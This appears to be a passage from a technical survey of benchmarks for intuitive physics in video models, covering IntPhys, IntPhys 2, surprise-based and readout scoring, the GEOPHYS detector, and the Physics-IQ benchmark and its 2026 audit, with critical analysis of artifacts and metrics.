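When a moving object broke continuity behind a screen, people were wrong slightly more than half the time, so they were effectively guessing. These scores are a poor estimate of the best a machine could do. Raters earned a dollar for about seven minutes of work, so they may not have watched closely, and some of the changes were hard to see.

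People did far better on IntPhys 2. Raters first watched ten videos, all possible, to get used to the look of the game engine. Each then judged up to 96 more, in random order, on a four-point scale from completely implausible to very plausible. Three people rated each of the 1,416 videos, and Bordes and colleagues took the majority judgment, which was correct for 96.44% of the main set and 92.44% of the held-out set. Raters found permanence easiest, with at least 99% correct whether the camera was fixed or moving. They did worst on changes to an object's appearance when the camera moved, at about 90%.

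These figures are for groups of three, and a single person would probably score lower. If the raters' mistakes were independent, a majority of three would reach 96.4% if each person was right about 89% of the time, and 92.4% if each was right about 83% of the time. Raters tend to make mistakes on the same videos, so individual scores are probably between these estimates and the group scores. Each rater also saw all four videos of a scene and could compare them from memory, whereas the language models judged each video without seeing the others. The comparison therefore favours people a little, though their lead is real.

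On IntPhys-X, people averaged 94.8% on the scenarios that need no learning and 86.5% on the three that do. Their accuracy on the timing of computer-generated impacts fell from 95.0% to 72.1% when the video ran at two frames per second. Some of the models see only a few frames per second, so their failure on this scenario may come partly from the low frame rate rather than a lack of understanding.

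### Checking for giveaways

One way to find hidden clues is to run the test on untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues tested 20 copies of V-JEPA's network with random weights. On IntPhys, the copies averaged between 51% and 52% for each principle. On GRASP, they averaged 54.1% for permanence, 54.3% for inertia, 55.0% for continuity, 55.3% for gravity and 58.4% for support.

A network with random weights can score above chance because its outputs still differ between images. If the impossible videos contain more sudden changes, for example, its prediction error may be higher on them. Garrido and colleagues also chose the length of video context that gave each model its best score on each principle. This can raise the score further, because the best of several chance-level scores tends to be higher than a single one.

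On inertia, trained V-JEPA models averaged 62.0%, 12 points above guessing but only about 8 above the untrained networks. A single untrained network isn't a reliable baseline, because scores vary widely between them. On support, their scores had a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so one could easily score 48% and another 69%.

Testing with an untrained network will miss some clues. IntPhys had passed this check, but Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that noise in the images revealed the answer in nearly every pair of videos. The game engine adds noise to each rendering that is too faint for people to see, one or two grey levels out of 255. Each impossible video joins parts of two renderings, so its noise changes abruptly at the join.

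They showed this with a detector that has no model of objects or motion. It finds the first frame at which the two videos of a pair differ, then picks the one whose still background changes more at that moment. The detector scored 99.8%, failing on 12 of 6,480 pairs. Their trained model's prediction error also jumped at the join, sometimes seconds before the screen fell and revealed anything impossible.

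The repaired version, IntPhys v1.1, keeps the same pairs but copies pixel values from the possible video into the impossible one wherever matching pixels differ by three grey levels or less. The best score that Villar-Corrales and colleagues measured fell from 99.4% to 70.8%. The repair could also erase a few genuine clues, such as the soft edge of a shadow, but that seems unlikely to explain a fall of almost 30 points.

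High scores on the original IntPhys are therefore unreliable evidence of physical understanding. V-JEPA equalled or beat people on every principle, but people couldn't see the noise, so that result is unreliable too. The models that Riochet and colleagues tested in 2018 predicted objects' outlines instead of pixels, and they scored at chance when the violation was hidden. That makes sense if outlines discard the noise, though those models were also much weaker.

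IntPhys 2 has no joins, but rendering can still affect its scores. Two renderings of the same scene may differ slightly because a cloud has drifted, the wind has changed or the video was compressed differently. These differences add randomness but, unlike the noise at a join, don't reveal the right answer. The randomness matters when a model's surprise is nearly the same for both videos of a pair, because a tiny change could then reverse the result. Su and colleagues found that the two values were usually this close for the V-JEPA models they examined.

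The debug set includes three renderings of every video to measure this effect. Bordes and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it gave the right answer for all three. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random on each rendering will pass 12.5% of the time, but one that calls every video possible will pass 50% of the time because its answer never changes. Testers who use this rule should also report ordinary accuracy and check how often the model's three answers agree.

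## Scoring the detection of impossible events

To score a VoE test, the tester turns each video into a number and then compares the numbers under some rule. The choices made at both steps matter a lot. For example, the same four surprise values from one scene can score 100% under one common metric and 0 under another.

### Surprise from prediction error

For latent and pixel predictors, the tester slides a short window along the video. Within each window, the model receives the first few frames, called the *context*, and predicts the ones that follow. The surprise for that window is the distance between the prediction and what the video actually contains. In simplified notation, Garrido and colleagues measure it as

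$$S_t = \bigl\lVert\, p\bigl(f(\text{context}_t)\bigr) - g(\text{future}_t)\,\bigr\rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $p$ is the predictor, and the bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The target comes from $g$. For V-JEPA, $g$ encodes the whole window and keeps only the features of the later frames. For VideoMAEv2, it returns the later frames themselves, with the pixels normalised within each small patch. The rest of the procedure is the same for both models.

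The tester then combines the windows into one number per video, usually with the mean or the maximum:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W} S_t \qquad\qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_{t\in W} S_t$$

where $W$ is the set of starting points. Garrido and colleagues moved the window two frames at a time.

Surprise values can be compared only within one model, because V-JEPA's surprise is measured in units of its own features and VideoMAEv2's in pixel units. The differences between videos are also small. On the permanence videos of IntPhys, V-JEPA's mean surprise was about 0.57, and the impossible videos averaged 0.008 (1.4%) higher than their possible partners.

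### Surprise from denoising

A text-to-video generator has no context frames to predict from, so *LikePhys* uses the task that diffusion models learn in training. The tester adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a video $x$, has the network estimate the noise, and measures the error:

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the video after adding noise at level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that noise. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, which the study took over ten noise levels. Both videos in a pair get the same noise.

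The error only approximately indicates the likelihood the model assigns to a video, because it is tied to a bound on that likelihood, and the bound may be looser for one video than for the other.

The study's score is the *Plausibility Preference Error* (PPE), the share of comparisons in which the possible video does not get the lower denoising error. Each scenario has ten variations with different shapes, textures and settings. Within a variation, the tester compares every possible video with every impossible one and calculates an error rate:

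$$e = \frac{\text{number of comparisons with } L(\text{possible}) \ge L(\text{impossible})}{\text{number of comparisons}}$$

The PPE is the average of $e$ over the ten variations. Lower is better, and chance is 50%. A PPE of 40% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 60%.

Twelve generators had average error rates between 43.6% and 60.8% on twelve scenarios that ranged from colliding balls to moving shadows, but the rates varied widely by scenario. The best model, Hunyuan, had an error rate of 21.7% on pendulums and 77.1% on waving cloth, which means that its denoising error was lower for the impossible cloth video about three times out of four. The study suggests that impossible events may sometimes be visually simpler. In one of the impossible cloth videos, for instance, parts of the cloth freeze, and still cloth is presumably easier to denoise than moving cloth. Denoising error therefore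 reflects how complicated a video is as well as how plausible it is.

Scores for single scenarios are also imprecise. The increments between scores suggest that each scenario has 50 to 90 comparisons, and random guessing on 60 comparisons will usually score between 37% and 63%.

The ranking of models may partly reflect how much video each one receives. *LikePhys* used each model's recommended settings, giving AnimateDiff 16 frames and LTX 161, and found that errors usually fell as the number of frames rose. The method also needs the network's noise estimates, so it cannot be used on closed models.

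As a check, people rated videos from the same generators, and the study compared the two rankings of the models. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.44, so about 72% of the pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

### Responses from readouts and questions

A readout gives each video a plausibility score, which the tester can use in place of surprise. Because the readout has to train on impossible videos as well as possible ones, it can learn any artifact that the designers accidentally left in the impossible ones. At the least, all four videos of a scene set should be in the same split, either training or test.

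The chance level for a language model depends on the form of the question it is asked. When Garrido and colleagues asked which of two videos was impossible, they counted answers such as "both are plausible" as wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave such answers about 10–15% of the time, so guessing on all the other pairs would have given it a score of about 43–45% instead of 50%.

The alternative is to show one video and ask whether it is possible. The wording of the question then affects how readily the model answers "impossible". One prompt in *LikePhys*, written for judging generated videos, includes instructions to be strict and to reply only 0 or 1. Asking for strictness will probably produce more verdicts of "impossible", which raises accuracy on the impossible videos and lowers it on the possible ones.

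Yes-or-no answers also don't show how confident the model is. A tester with access to the model's internals can read the probability it assigns to each answer. Garrido and colleagues did this for Qwen2-VL's choice between two videos and found that the probabilities were often close to 0.5.

### One scene, four metrics

Suppose a scene set has these surprise values:

| | Possible video | Impossible partner |
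|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Second pair | 0.50 | 0.55 |

*Pairwise accuracy* compares each impossible video with its own partner. Both impossible videos have the higher surprise, so the score is 100%.

The *AUC* compares every impossible video with every possible one. Three of the four comparisons are correct and the fourth is wrong, because 0.35 is lower than 0.50, so the score is 75%. Testers usually compute the AUC over a whole benchmark, where differences between scenes can lower it further.

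*Single-video accuracy* requires a surprise threshold above which a video counts as impossible. Suppose two possible videos have surprise scores of 0.30 and 0.50, and two impossible videos have scores of 0.35 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.40 misclassifies the videos at 0.50 and 0.35, which gives 50% accuracy. A threshold of 0.52 misclassifies only the video at 0.35, which gives 75%. The tester therefore has to set the threshold on other videos, or the score will partly measure how well the threshold fits the test videos.

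*Whole-scene accuracy* gives credit only if every impossible video has a higher surprise than every possible one:

$$\min(S_{\text{impossible}}) > \max(S_{\text{possible}})$$

Here the minimum is 0.35 and the maximum is 0.50, so the scene scores 0. Chance is 1 in 6, because there are six ways to pick the top two of the four videos and only one is right.

The last column of the table applies to a system that answers yes or no by tossing a coin for each video. Such a system often gives two videos the same answer, and pairwise and whole-scene accuracy here count these ties as failures.

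| Metric | Score in the example | Chance with graded scores | Chance with yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| AUC | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Single-video accuracy, threshold 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole-scene accuracy | 0% | 16.7% | 6.25% |

Pairwise accuracy also depends on how the tester pairs the videos. Each possible video in a scene set has two impossible counterparts, one with the same opening and one with the same ending. In this example, matching 0.30 with 0.55 and 0.50 with 0.35 would lower pairwise accuracy from 100% to 50%. Papers should therefore report how the videos were paired.

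The choice of metric can also change the gap between two models. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, a readout on V-JEPA 2 reached 82.8% single-video accuracy on IntPhys 2, and one on the video generator LTX-Video reached 64.2%. Their whole-scene accuracies were 78.4% and 43.1%, so the gap was 19 points on the first metric and 35 on the second.

Pairwise accuracy suits tests of whether a model registers a violation at all. Single-video accuracy is closer to the practical task of flagging impossible clips, which come without a matched video for comparison. Whole-scene accuracy best guards against rewarding a system that always assigns higher surprise to one kind of ending. Publishing the surprise value of every video would let readers compute all four metrics.

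### Mean or maximum

A violation may affect only a few windows. If it raises the surprise from 0.5 to 0.7 in three windows out of 50, the maximum rises by 0.2 but the mean by only 0.012. When the two videos of a pair are otherwise identical, this small rise in the mean is enough to identify the impossible one. When the tester judges videos one at a time, differences between scenes hide the rise, because a busy scene is harder to predict throughout than a plain one.

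Garrido and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. On IntPhys, mean surprise worked better for pairs and maximum surprise worked better for single videos. For object permanence, the surprise of impossible videos exceeded that of possible ones by about 0.6 standard deviations with the mean and about 1.5 with the maximum.

The maximum can also be high for ordinary events that are hard to predict, such as an object entering the picture. Garrido and colleagues reduced this problem on IntPhys by trying several context lengths at each starting frame and keeping the lowest surprise. If a longer context already includes the new object, the surprise drops, whereas a real violation should be hard to predict from any context.

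### How much of the video the model sees

A window's length in seconds depends on its frame rate and number of frames. In the V-JEPA tests, a window covered 2.1 seconds on IntPhys, 3.2 on GRASP and 5.3 on InfLevel. For the same number of frames, a lower frame rate lengthens the window but loses fast motion.

If an object stays out of view for longer than the model's window, the test can't measure physical knowledge. Suppose a scene set has openings A and B and endings X and Y. The possible videos are AX and BY, and the impossible ones are AY and BX. Since no window includes both an opening and an ending, the total surprise of a video is the surprise of its opening plus that of its ending. The model gets the pair AX and AY right only if Y is more surprising than X, and the pair BY and BX right only if X is more surprising than Y. It therefore gets exactly one of the two pairs right and scores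 50%.

The length of a model's input window matters for IntPhys 2, where objects stay out of view for longer than in earlier benchmarks. A tester should compare the window with how long objects stay hidden before concluding that a model lacks object permanence. InfLevel has a similar problem, because its gravity and solidity tests can't be answered without seeing an opening event that shows how the objects work. V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on those two principles, which may only mean that its window was too short.

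Scores also depend on how each video is split between context and prediction. Garrido and colleagues chose their settings for each benchmark from up to 30 combinations of frame rate, window length and context length, so luck may have raised their scores. The IntPhys development set has 60 pairs per principle, and the best of 30 independent guessers on 60 pairs would score about 63% on average. The settings are not independent, so the inflation from choosing the best one is smaller. Luck could explain a score of 60% on that set, but not V-JEPA's 98%.

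It is fairer to choose the settings on one group of scenes and test on another, or to fix them in advance. Garrido and colleagues also tested V-JEPA with a fixed context of two frames, predicting the next 14, and it lost only a little accuracy.

### Scoring only where the violation shows

Standard scoring averages the error over the whole picture. V-JEPA divides a frame into 196 patches, and a vanished ball may occupy four of them. An extra error of 0.07 in those four patches raises the average by only 0.0014, which small differences elsewhere can easily cancel. Errors in the background can also make the impossible video look more surprising for reasons unrelated to the violation.

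*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (November 2026) tested an alternative. For each matched pair, the researchers marked the first frame in which the violation was visible and the patches it affected, then computed surprise for the whole picture and for the marked patches alone. The table shows the results for one V-JEPA model on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts.

| | Right on the marked patches | Wrong on the marked patches |
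|---|---|---|
| Right on the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong on the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

The two methods disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%), which is a poor guide to how often they would disagree for a good model. The model tested here was small, trained on video from cameras worn by young children, and about an eighth of the way through its training. It was right on 44% of the pairs by one method and 47% by the other, so the disagreement is mostly between two scores no better than guessing. The methods agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, about 59% partway through and about 89% at the end.

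Results from two other models are better evidence for localised scoring. A V-JEPA model trained on similar footage from three children scored about 80% on continuity using the whole picture but 54% using the marked patches, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. A much larger V-JEPA model's score rose from about 68% to 73% with the marked patches.

Localised scoring can also mislead. In one IntPhys pair, three models had a higher error for the possible video than for the impossible one at the place where the violation showed. According to the study, this may be because the possible video had a moving object there, while the impossible one had only an empty patch of floor, which is easy to predict. Scoring complete scene sets should balance this out, because the object wrongly missing in one impossible video is wrongly present in the other. It therefore seems best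 to use localised scores as a check on the usual ones.

### What readouts find inside video generators

Generators do badly when scored by denoising error, but their internal states may still contain information about plausibility. Esmati and colleagues tested this by running three generators in reverse, from a finished video back to noise in 100 steps, and recording the internal states along the way. They trained linear readouts on 60% of the clips and tested them on the rest.

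Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the best generator, WAN, had a single-video accuracy of 81.3%, against 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. All three generators beat both sizes of V-JEPA 2 and both sizes of VideoMAE. Readouts on the compressed video that the generators take as input scored 50%, so the generators' own processing must make the information available. With 20 reverse steps instead of 100, WAN's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, even though the reconstructed videos still looked faithful.

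The lead disappeared on IntPhys 2, where generators and encoders were roughly level and every model scored between about 55% and 68%. This may be entirely because IntPhys 2 is harder. But the original IntPhys also has faint noise that gives away its impossible videos, and a trained readout could learn to use it. If the study used that version, the noise may explain part of the high scores there. It can't explain the high scores on InfLevel, whose videos come from a laboratory.

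*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* shows that the ranking also depends on the readout. It compares a linear readout, which receives the average of a clip's features, with an attentive readout, which receives the features of every patch at every moment and can relate them to one another. The table gives whole-scene accuracy (%) on 51 scene sets from IntPhys 2, where chance is 16.7%.

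| Model | Linear readout | Attentive readout |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LTX-Video (generator) | 49.7 | 48.4 |

LTX-Video is near the top with a linear readout and last with an attentive one. Both studies therefore find that generators do well with a linear readout, but their lead disappears with a stronger one. The individual scores are rough, since each scene set counts for two percentage points and a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

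In one of two controls, the same study retrained the attentive readout on shuffled labels, and the readout's scores fell to between 8% and 20%, close to chance. A readout that could score well by memorising the test's structure would still have scored high.

The other control shuffled the frames of each test clip. Most models lost 16 to 27 points with the attentive readout, but V-JEPA 2.1 lost nothing. That may be only weak evidence against the model, because frame order may not matter much in these scenes. If some frames show one object and others show two, and nothing has entered or left, the video is impossible in any order. Shuffling is a better control for principles like continuity, where the object's path matters.

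### Still-image features as a detector

The highest published score on IntPhys 2 comes from a method that uses no video model. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reported a pairwise accuracy of 93.3%, close to the 96.4% that people reached. The study used four image encoders, none trained on video or physics. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from still images without labels, while CORnet-S and VOneNet have designs modelled on the primate visual system.

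The method passes each frame through an encoder and averages the features over the frame to get one point $z_t$ in a high-dimensional space, so a video becomes a path through that space. Earlier work in neuroscience found that the visual system tends to straighten the paths of natural videos, so Internò and colleagues expected possible videos to give smooth paths and violations to disturb them. They measured smoothness with five signals, using the step $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ between neighbouring frames and the angle $\theta_t$ between one step and the next.

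| Signal | Calculation | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Speed variation | Standard deviation of $\lVert v_t\rVert$ | The path moves in uneven steps |
| Curvature | Average of $\theta_t$ | The path bends a lot |
| Angle consistency | Standard deviation of $\theta_t$ | The path bends unevenly |
| Acceleration | Average of $\lVert v_{t+1} - v_t\rVert^2$ | The steps change abruptly |
| Prediction residual | Average distance from a linear prediction based on the last few points | The next point is hard to extrapolate |

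The method also requires choosing which encoder layer to use. Internò and colleagues say they chose the layer with the largest curvature gap between possible and impossible videos on a validation split of *LikePhys*. They also used *LikePhys* to pick one signal per encoder. To combine the four encoders, they tried a majority vote and a rule called OR, which uses the result from the most confident encoder.

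| Detector | LikePhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| DINOv3 | 80.8% | 60.5% |
| CORnet-S | 78.2% | 61.1% |
| VOneNet | 77.6% | 61.7% |
| Majority vote | 90.9% | 77.5% |
| OR | 98.3% | 93.3% |

Internò and colleagues call the link between these paths and plausibility "purely statistical" and don't claim that the encoders represent physics. They also note that the signals are the same when a video plays backwards, so the method can't tell a glass shattering from its shards coming back together.

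There are good reasons to doubt the 93.3%, including how the study chose layers. It used a different layer of DINOv3 and a different stage of CORnet-S for IntPhys 2 than for *LikePhys*. Its appendix compares layers by their accuracy on IntPhys 2 itself, taking the best of the five signals at each layer, so the selection seems to have used the test videos. Each encoder had roughly 70 combinations of layer and signal, and the best of 70 random guessers would average about 55% on the 506 pairs. The single encoders did better than that, but their true advantage over guessing is probably smaller than in the table.

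The study's overall scores also conflict with its breakdown of the results. The OR rule scored 85.3% on easy scenes, 92.0% on medium ones and 89.9% on hard ones, which cannot average to the 93.3% reported overall. VOneNet scored between 50.0% and 52.9% on every part of the benchmark, yet 61.7% overall.

The biggest problem is the OR rule. The four encoders are right on 60.5% of the pairs on average. If the most confident one were right 93.3% of the time, the other three would have to average 49.6%, which is about chance. Only whichever encoder was most confident would then provide useful information, which is possible but very unlikely.

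A simpler explanation is that the calculation counted a pair as correct whenever at least one of the four encoders was right. Four random guesses per pair would score 93.75% under that rule. The rule can't be used to detect impossible events, because choosing the right encoder requires already knowing the answer. A small side test on 18 pairs from brain studies fits this explanation, since each encoder was right on 9 to 11 pairs and the majority vote on 10, but OR was right on all 18. The published numbers don't prove this, but the code is public, so someone could check. Until then, the single-encoder scores are the safest to cite.

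If the 93.3% held up, it would be better evidence about IntPhys 2 than about the encoders. Curvature and acceleration are averages over groups of three neighbouring frames, so they can't connect an opening with an ending that comes seconds later. As with short windows, they should score exactly 50% on a scene set whose endings swap perfectly. A score well above that would mean that the videos differ in some way unrelated to the violation. The two signals are therefore a simple test for giveaways in any new benchmark that hides its violations.

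The high scores on *LikePhys* are easier to explain. Many of its violations are sudden jumps in plain view, and all twelve of its scenarios include videos with the frames out of order. A measure of smoothness should catch most of these without any knowledge of physics. The twelve generators scored close to chance on the same videos, so denoising error can miss violations that are obvious from comparing neighbouring frames.

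## Comparing generated video with filmed footage

In visual state generation, the tester gives the system an image or short clip of the start of an event, usually with a text description, and the system generates the rest. The tester then compares the result with footage of what really happened.

Scoring a generated video against filmed footage is harder than scoring a yes-or-no answer, because visual similarity doesn't reliably show whether the physics matches. Even a perfect system wouldn't match the footage exactly, because no real experiment runs exactly the same way twice.

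### Why picture-quality measures aren't enough

Researchers already had several ways to compare videos, and the simplest is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Suppose a ball covers 1% of the frame and differs from the background by half the brightness range. If the ball vanishes from the generated video, the MSE is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, and the PSNR is 26 decibels. The MSE and PSNR are the same if the ball moves correctly but the whole picture is too bright by 5% of the brightness range.

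The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the picture. It tolerates a change in brightness better. But most windows contain only background, so an error in one small object still has little effect on the average score.

*Fréchet Video Distance* (FVD) compares two sets of videos instead of individual ones. A neural network turns each video into a list of features, and the measure compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

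$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

FVD does not compare each generated video with its own real counterpart, so a generator that gave every experiment the ending of a different one could still score well.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, argue that these measures work as intended but can't show whether a generator gets the physics right. They built Physics-IQ to test this.

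### How Physics-IQ works

The benchmark consists of 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, optics, thermodynamics and magnetism. Some are deliberately unusual, so that a generator can't succeed by reproducing familiar footage. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes and interrupts the chain. The team ran each experiment twice and filmed it with three fixed cameras, from the left, centre and right, which produced 396 eight-second videos.

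The system has to generate the last five seconds of an eight-second video. Some generators accept the first three seconds as a clip, while others accept only the last frame of that clip, called the *switch frame*. The team chose this frame by hand for each experiment. In the domino scenes, it shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. Almost all generators also receive a written description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome.

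The tester generates a continuation for each of the 198 videos in the first take. Software then finds the moving parts of the real and generated videos in four steps:

1. Convert each frame to grey and blur it slightly.
2. Keep a running average of the frames as an estimate of the background.
3. Mark every pixel that differs from the background by more than a threshold.
4. Clean up the result, removing small specks and filling small holes.

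The output is a *motion mask*, a black-and-white video that is white wherever something is moving. The method relies on a still camera. If the real motion covers 5% of the frame and a drifting camera makes half of the generated frame count as moving, the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks can't exceed 0.1, however realistic the generated physics is.

Physics-IQ compares the masks in three ways. *Spatial IoU* asks only where anything moved at any time during the clip. *Spatiotemporal IoU* compares the masks frame by frame, so the timing has to be right as well. *Weighted spatial IoU* takes into account how much of the time each pixel was moving. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the shares of frames in which pixel $i$ moves in the real and generated videos, it is

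$$\frac{\sum_i \min(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i,b_i)}$$

The table shows what each measure would give for a small ball rolling across a tabletop, assuming perfect masks and enough time for the ball to finish its path.

| Generated video | Spatial | Spatiotemporal | Weighted spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ball starts a second late | 1 | Near 0 | 1 |
| Ball rolls at half speed | 1 | Near 0 | 0.5 |
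| Ball rolls the same path backwards | 1 | Near 0 | 1 |

The first three measures don't depend on what the moving object looks like. A ball that turns into an orange halfway across could still score 1 on all of them. The fourth measure, the MSE between the pixels of the two videos, is meant to catch such changes.

Anyone reimplementing the benchmark should start from the published code. The paper describes spatiotemporal IoU as an average over frames, but its formula pools all the frames into one ratio, and the two can give different numbers.

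### The ceiling and the first results

Physics-IQ uses its second take to estimate the *physical variance*, the difference between two real recordings of the same experiment. The tester scores the second take against the first as if a generator had produced it, and the result is the upper limit for every generator. The final score combines the four measures so that one real take scored against the other gets 100.

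Motamed and colleagues tested eight systems. The table shows six of them.

| Video | Spatial IoU | Spatiotemporal IoU | Weighted spatial IoU | MSE | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second real take | 0.678 | 0.535 | 0.577 | 0.002 | 100 |
| VideoPoet, from a clip | 0.204 | 0.164 | 0.137 | 0.010 | 29.5 |
| Lumiere, from a clip | 0.170 | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.013 | 23.0 |
| Runway Gen 3, from an image | 0.201 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 22.8 |
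| VideoPoet, from an image | 0.141 | 0.126 | 0.087 | 0.012 | 20.3 |
| Lumiere, from an image | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 19.0 |
| Sora, from an image | 0.138 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 10.0 |

The best system scored 29.5. The test is strict, since even two real runs of the same experiment overlap only about half when compared frame by frame (first row). A single measure can also mislead, as the image version of Lumiere had the lowest spatial IoU of all eight systems but the highest spatiotemporal IoU.

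To test whether realistic-looking videos also had better physics, the study showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each scene and asked which was generated. Gemini would be right 50% of the time if it could not tell them apart. It correctly identified Lumiere's clip-based videos 86.9% of the time. Sora's videos were the hardest to identify, at 55.6%, but had the lowest physics score.

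Across the eight systems, the correlation between realism and physics was not significant (magnitude 0.46, p = 0.25). With only eight systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant, so the test could have detected only a very strong link and doesn't show that the two are unrelated. Sora's low score also came partly from cuts and camera movement, which the prompt told it to avoid. Still, the result shows that a convincing video can have badly wrong physics. In one Runway video, a burning match touches water and a lit candle appears from nowhere, although every frame looks good.

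### The 2026 audit

Physics-IQ soon became a standard test for new video generators, and some developers began optimising for it. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) audits the benchmark and presents a corrected version. Two of the original creators advised on the work. The audit found three faults.

The first was unclear prompts, which affected 69 of the 198 videos (34.8%). Some prompts were wrong, such as one that described a paintbrush on a rotating platform when the brush rotates and the platform doesn't. Others left out something a viewer would need, such as how fast a tennis ball rolls towards a rubber duck. The corrected prompts follow the audit's standard, which is that a person should be able to predict the outcome with high confidence from the prompt and the opening frame, but the prompt shouldn't make the answer obvious.

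It is hard to describe the starting conditions in a prompt without revealing the outcome. In the new tennis-ball prompt, the ball hits the duck, which implies a minimum speed but also gives away part of the outcome. The system still has to predict what happens to the duck.

Each new prompt also includes fixed text about the camera and the style, which the tester arranges to suit the generator. The old prompts asked for "no camera movement", but many models handle negatives badly, so the new ones describe a locked-off shot instead. They also state that the scene contains only the described objects and actions, because generators can add others. Given the old prompt for a duck sitting on a table, the generator Wan 2.2 added a hand that reached in and touched the duck.

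The second fault, found in 59 videos, was stray motion in the reference film. In some, the tool that drops an object keeps moving after it lets go, and in others a turntable under the experiment keeps turning. The motion masks include all of this as part of the event, and a large moving tool can easily count for more than a small falling ball. The team watched the videos, noted when each physical effect ended and where the stray motion occurred, and froze those parts of the picture.

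The audit reports refining 57.6% of the samples, but its counts give 54.5%. It lists 69 videos with unclear prompts and 59 with stray motion, and 20 videos are in both groups, so the total is 108.

### How the averaging changed

The third fault was the way the original score combined the videos. Let $v_n$ be a generator's value on video $n$, and let $r_n$ be the ceiling for that video, obtained by comparing the two real takes. According to the audit, the original score is

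$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{M}\frac{\sum_n v_n^{M}}{\sum_n r_n^{M}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\left(v_n^{\mathrm{MSE}}-r_n^{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

where $M$ runs over the three IoU measures and $N$ is the number of videos. For each IoU measure, the score adds up the values and ceilings over the whole benchmark and divides only at the end. The 2025 calculation may have differed slightly, since this formula and the published averages give VideoPoet 27.4 instead of 29.5.

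For example, suppose a generator has a spatial IoU of 0.1 on one video and 0.6 on another, and the ceilings are 0.2 and 0.8. The pooled score is (0.1 + 0.6) / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.70. Scoring each video separately gives 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.625. Pooling gives the second video four times the weight of the first because its ceiling is four times as high, so experiments that repeat almost exactly count for more than those that vary from take to take.

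Physics-IQ Verified scores each video separately and then takes a plain average:

$$s_n = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1,\frac{r_n^{\mathrm{MSE}}}{v_n^{\mathrm{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{M}\min\left(1,\frac{v_n^{M}}{r_n^{M}}\right)\right]$$

Capping each ratio at 1 stops a very good result on one video from making up for a poor one on another. Separate scores also let a developer see which experiments a generator fails.

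The new formula gives much more weight to squared error, and therefore to errors of colour and texture. In the original score, VideoPoet's MSE of 0.010 against a ceiling of 0.002 lowered its score by only 0.8 points. If every video had those values, VideoPoet would lose 20 of the 25 points available for MSE under the new formula.

It also means that a video that just repeats the switch frame can score above zero. Wherever something moves in the film, such a video scores zero on the three IoU measures because it has no motion to overlap, but it still gets some credit for squared error. The score of a frozen frame would be a useful baseline to publish with the results.

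### Which fix did what

Rädsch and colleagues gave six generators the switch frame and a prompt as the starting point for each video. Each generator made four full sets of videos with the old prompts and four with the new ones. The team scored all the videos with and without each of the other two fixes, so the effect of each fix can be measured separately. In the table, each middle column applies one fix to the original benchmark.

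| Generator | Original | New prompts only | Cleaned film only | New averaging only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 33.5 | 31.1 | 39.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 30.6 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 27.8 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 26.5 |

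The new prompts raised five of the six scores. Sora 2's score doubled, largely because its camera moved less, but it was still well below the same product's score in October 2025. Wan 2.2's score fell, and the audit doesn't explain why.

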